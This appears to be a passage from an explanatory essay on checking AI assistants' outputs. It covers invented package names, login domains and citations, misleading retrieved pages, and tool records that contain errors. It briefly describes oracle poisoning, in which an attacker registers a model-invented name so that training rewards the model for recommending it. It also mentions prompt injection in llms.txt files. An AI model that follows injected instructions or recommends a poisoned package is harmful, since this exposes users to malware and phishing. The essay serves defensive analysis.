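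Registries handle removed malware differently, which changes the result of a lookup. Churilov found 13 npm names that models still suggest even though npm has replaced the malicious packages with placeholders, so a simple lookup shows that these packages exist. PyPI had removed ten malicious packages outright, so a lookup there finds nothing.

### Defences for packages

Developers have several better checks, and each misses something different.

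| Defence | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned dependency list | The project stores the exact version and hash of each package and installs only those | A bad package that someone has already added to the list |
| Approved registry | Computers install only from a collection that the company has reviewed | An approved package that is wrong for the task |
| Age check | Software refuses packages first published within, say, the last 30 days | Old lookalikes such as `tabula`, and malware that has waited |
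| Publisher check | Software compares the package's owner with the organisation that makes the product | A stolen account, or a product whose owner is unknown |

A pinned list is useful for repeated installations because the hash reveals any change to the package. It doesn't help when a package is first chosen, which is when a model's invented package name does harm. An approved registry helps with that first choice, but someone has to maintain it. Spracklen and colleagues consider curated lists more effective than a plain existence check but still "blunt and reactive".

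Age and publisher checks work best together. In August 2026, Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* described an attacker who spread 846 packages across many throwaway accounts. Blocking one busy publisher would have achieved little, but a rule against new packages from unknown accounts would have held them back while researchers investigated. It's unclear whether AI played any part in the names. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* attributes them to slopsquatting in its headline, but its text acknowledges that they may be random.

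Developers can also make models invent fewer package names. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), retrieval lowered the average rate of invented names for Python from 24.7% to 11.5% across eight models. Spracklen and colleagues retrained one small model on valid names, which cut its rate from 16.1% to 2.7%, but its score on a standard programming test fell from 51.4% to 25.3%.

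Training against a registry has a further weakness, known as oracle poisoning. If the training software treats every registered name as valid, an attacker can register a name the model invented, and the model will then be rewarded for using that name instead of penalized. The model then learns to recommend the attacker's package.

### Login pages

A wrong login address can be as harmful as a wrong package, because the user may type a password into it. In 2025, the security company Netcraft asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands, using ordinary questions such as a request to replace a lost bookmark. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the answers contained 97 different domains:

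- 64 belonged to the right brand.
- 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive.
- 5 belonged to unrelated businesses.

Netcraft's data don't support its conclusion that more than one in three users could be sent to the wrong site, because it counts each domain once, however often the models gave it. If the models gave the right domain nine times and a wrong one once, half of the domains would be wrong but only a tenth of the answers.

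Search doesn't always prevent the problem. When Netcraft asked the search assistant Perplexity for the login page of the bank Wells Fargo, the top link was a live imitation on Google Sites, a free website builder.

*Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports a newer and much larger test. The test used 685,339 prompts about 913 brands and collected 2.1 million web addresses from two small models. More than a third of the addresses did not resolve. Unit 42 designed the prompts to provoke invented addresses, for example by asking for the administrator's dashboard of a shopping site, so the result isn't an estimate of errors in ordinary use.

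Unit 42 also reports about 250,000 unregistered domains that an attacker could claim, but its breakdown suggests fewer. Only about 87,600 of the addresses had an unregistered domain. The rest had an invented page or subdomain on a domain that already had an owner, and an outsider can't normally register those.

The individual cases are stronger evidence that such domains attract criminals. In March 2026, the models produced addresses on a domain resembling a postal service's online marketplace. Someone registered that domain 23 days later and used it to steal payment details. In another case, the gap was 51 days, and the site offered a malicious Android app. These dates don't prove that the attackers got the names from a model, since a criminal could think of the same plausible name independently. One attacker had registered a false bank domain 11 months before Unit 42's models produced it.

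A live page doesn't prove who owns it, because its operator controls the logo, the text and any claim to be official. One site with a malicious app copied the postal service's colours exactly. The padlock in a browser shows only that the connection to that address is encrypted, not that the address belongs to the bank named on the page.

An official directory, such as a banking regulator's register, can show whether a web address belongs to a named organization, because someone other than the website's operator has checked the match. Unit 42 uses similar evidence when it compares a new domain's registration date, owner and servers with those of the brand's known domains. A runtime can store the verified login addresses under handles and leave out the link if the directory has no entry for a bank.

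Software has to compare addresses with the directory exactly. Anthropic's documentation for its web fetch tool warns that a domain can contain a Cyrillic "а" that looks identical to the Latin letter. Permitting a domain in the tool also permits its subdomains, so a developer who permitted `google.com` would also permit pages on Google Sites, such as the false Wells Fargo page.

### Papers that exist only in indexes

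Scholarly indexes can end up with false entries even without an attacker. Google Scholar lists some works found only in other papers' references, and labels them as citations. This is useful for old books and reports that aren't online. But if a published paper cites an invented work, the index can list that work too. The next author searches for the title, finds the entry and cites it. Each new citation raises the entry's citation count and makes it look more credible.

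Such references existed before language models. In 2017, the management scholar Anne-Wil Harzing described a made-up paper called "The art of writing a scientific article", which the publisher Elsevier had used as a sample reference in its instructions to authors. Almost 400 papers had cited it, many of them probably because their authors forgot to delete the sample.

Language models can start the same process with far more titles, and automatic checkers can then reinforce it. CiteAudit, for example, accepted a non-existent survey paper that several web pages cited. The *Lancet* audit by Topaz and colleagues would also have missed an invented paper that had its own entry in Google Scholar, one of the four databases the audit searched.

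A checker should identify what kind of entry it has found. A record deposited by the publisher, or a copy of the paper itself, is good evidence that the paper exists. Without either, a high citation count shows only that many reference lists contain the same words. Some real works also lack both, so the checker should flag the reference for a person to review instead of rejecting it.

### Retrieved pages that mislead

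An assistant that searches the web reads text by strangers, some of whom write specifically for AI assistants. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 llms.txt files, the kind in which Schneier's researchers found unregistered names. The accompanying report, *What is actually inside llms.txt*, found that 2.54% of the files came from parked domains and advertised those domains to agents, and that 1.20% matched a list of spam words. A few contained instructions aimed at the model reading them, a technique called prompt injection.

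The first defence is to label each artefact with its source, including the address, the time and how it reached the context. The model receives everything as one stream of text, so it may not distinguish a user's request from a sentence on a web page. The runtime can enforce the distinction by making permissions depend on the label. For example, text from an unknown page could support a sentence in the answer but couldn't supply an installation command or a payment's destination.

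The runtime can also rank sources by trust, but the ranking should depend on the question. A company's documentation is a good source on how its product works but, as the 120 faulty files show, a weaker one on who owns a package name today. The registry records the current owner. An agent that needs both facts should check that the owner in the registry is the company that wrote the documentation.

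A second source helps only if it is independent of the first. Netcraft describes an attacker who used a fake programming interface for the cryptocurrency Solana to steal users' payments. The attacker promoted it with tutorials, forum answers and dozens of code repositories under several accounts. An assistant that searched for confirmation could have found many sources that all came from the attacker.

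The effect of shared origins is easy to calculate. Let $e$ be the chance that a source is wrong and $c$ the chance that the second source copied the first. If two independent wrong sources always happened to agree, the chance that both give the same wrong answer would be

$$ce + (1-c)e^2.$$

If each source is wrong 5% of the time ($e = 0.05$) and neither copies the other, both are wrong 0.25% of the time. If the second source is a copy half of the time, this rises to 2.6%, which removes half of the benefit of adding a second source. Counting websites is therefore a poor test of independence. A better test is whether the sources have different owners and different ways of knowing the fact, such as a power company's figures and a regulator's measurements.

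### Tools that return wrong data

A tool can carry out every call correctly and still return false data. Suppose an employee of the barrage operator types an extra zero, so the company's database lists the barrage as powering 150,000 homes instead of 15,000. The assistant queries the database, copies the number exactly and attaches a receipt with a valid signature. The answer is still false, and a reader could not tell that from the receipt.

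The first three versions of Churilov's study checked package names against lists from 2025, although the models ran in April 2026. The lookups worked, but some of the packages counted as invented already existed by then. Churilov had also counted module names as package names. Correcting these and smaller errors lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of invented package names from 4.62% to 3.63%.

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* describes a similar problem. Python's standard library modules don't need to be installed from PyPI, so a study that treats every name missing from PyPI as invented counts them as errors. In the paper's comparison, this mistake would have raised the average rate of names counted as invented from 24.7% to 32.3%.

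Churilov's latest version uses two methods to look up each name in the live registries and repeats both lookups at least 12 hours later. If the methods disagree, the result is "unknown". This catches a temporary fault or a broken interface, but it can't catch a false entry that both methods read. To catch that, the runtime needs a record maintained by someone else.

When there is no second record to check against, an assistant can limit the damage from a wrong record by attributing the claim to its source. The runtime can verify the sentence "The operator's database gave 150,000 homes on December 3", which stays true even if the number is wrong, but not "The barrage will power 150,000 homes". Naming the source also lets readers know whom to ask. The date needs care because a tool may return a stored copy that is older than the request.

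### When trusting the record keeper is a gain

Verification moves trust from the model to whoever keeps the record. The gain is clearest when the record itself makes the statement true. A page has the number 48213 because the website's database assigned it, so a model can get the number wrong in a way the database can't. A registry is authoritative in the same way about who owns a package name. But neither is authoritative about whether the page's contents are accurate or the package is safe.

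A scholarly index or a news page describes facts that it didn't create, so its value depends on how well its maintainers check them. Consulting it helps the assistant if the maintainers make fewer mistakes than the model on the question at hand and correct the errors that people report. A correction then reaches every assistant that reads the record, but a false entry can also mislead all of them.

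It also matters who can write to the record and what they could gain by lying. If a model invents 5% of its package names and someone has registered 1% of the inventions, checking for existence lowers the share of invented names from 5% to about 0.05%. But the names that remain are the ones somebody chose to register, probably including some that models repeat often. A hundredfold drop in invented titles would be excellent for a reading list, but if a command runs code on a company's computers, the remaining 0.05% could contain most of the danger. The runtime therefore needs a record that strangers can't edit.
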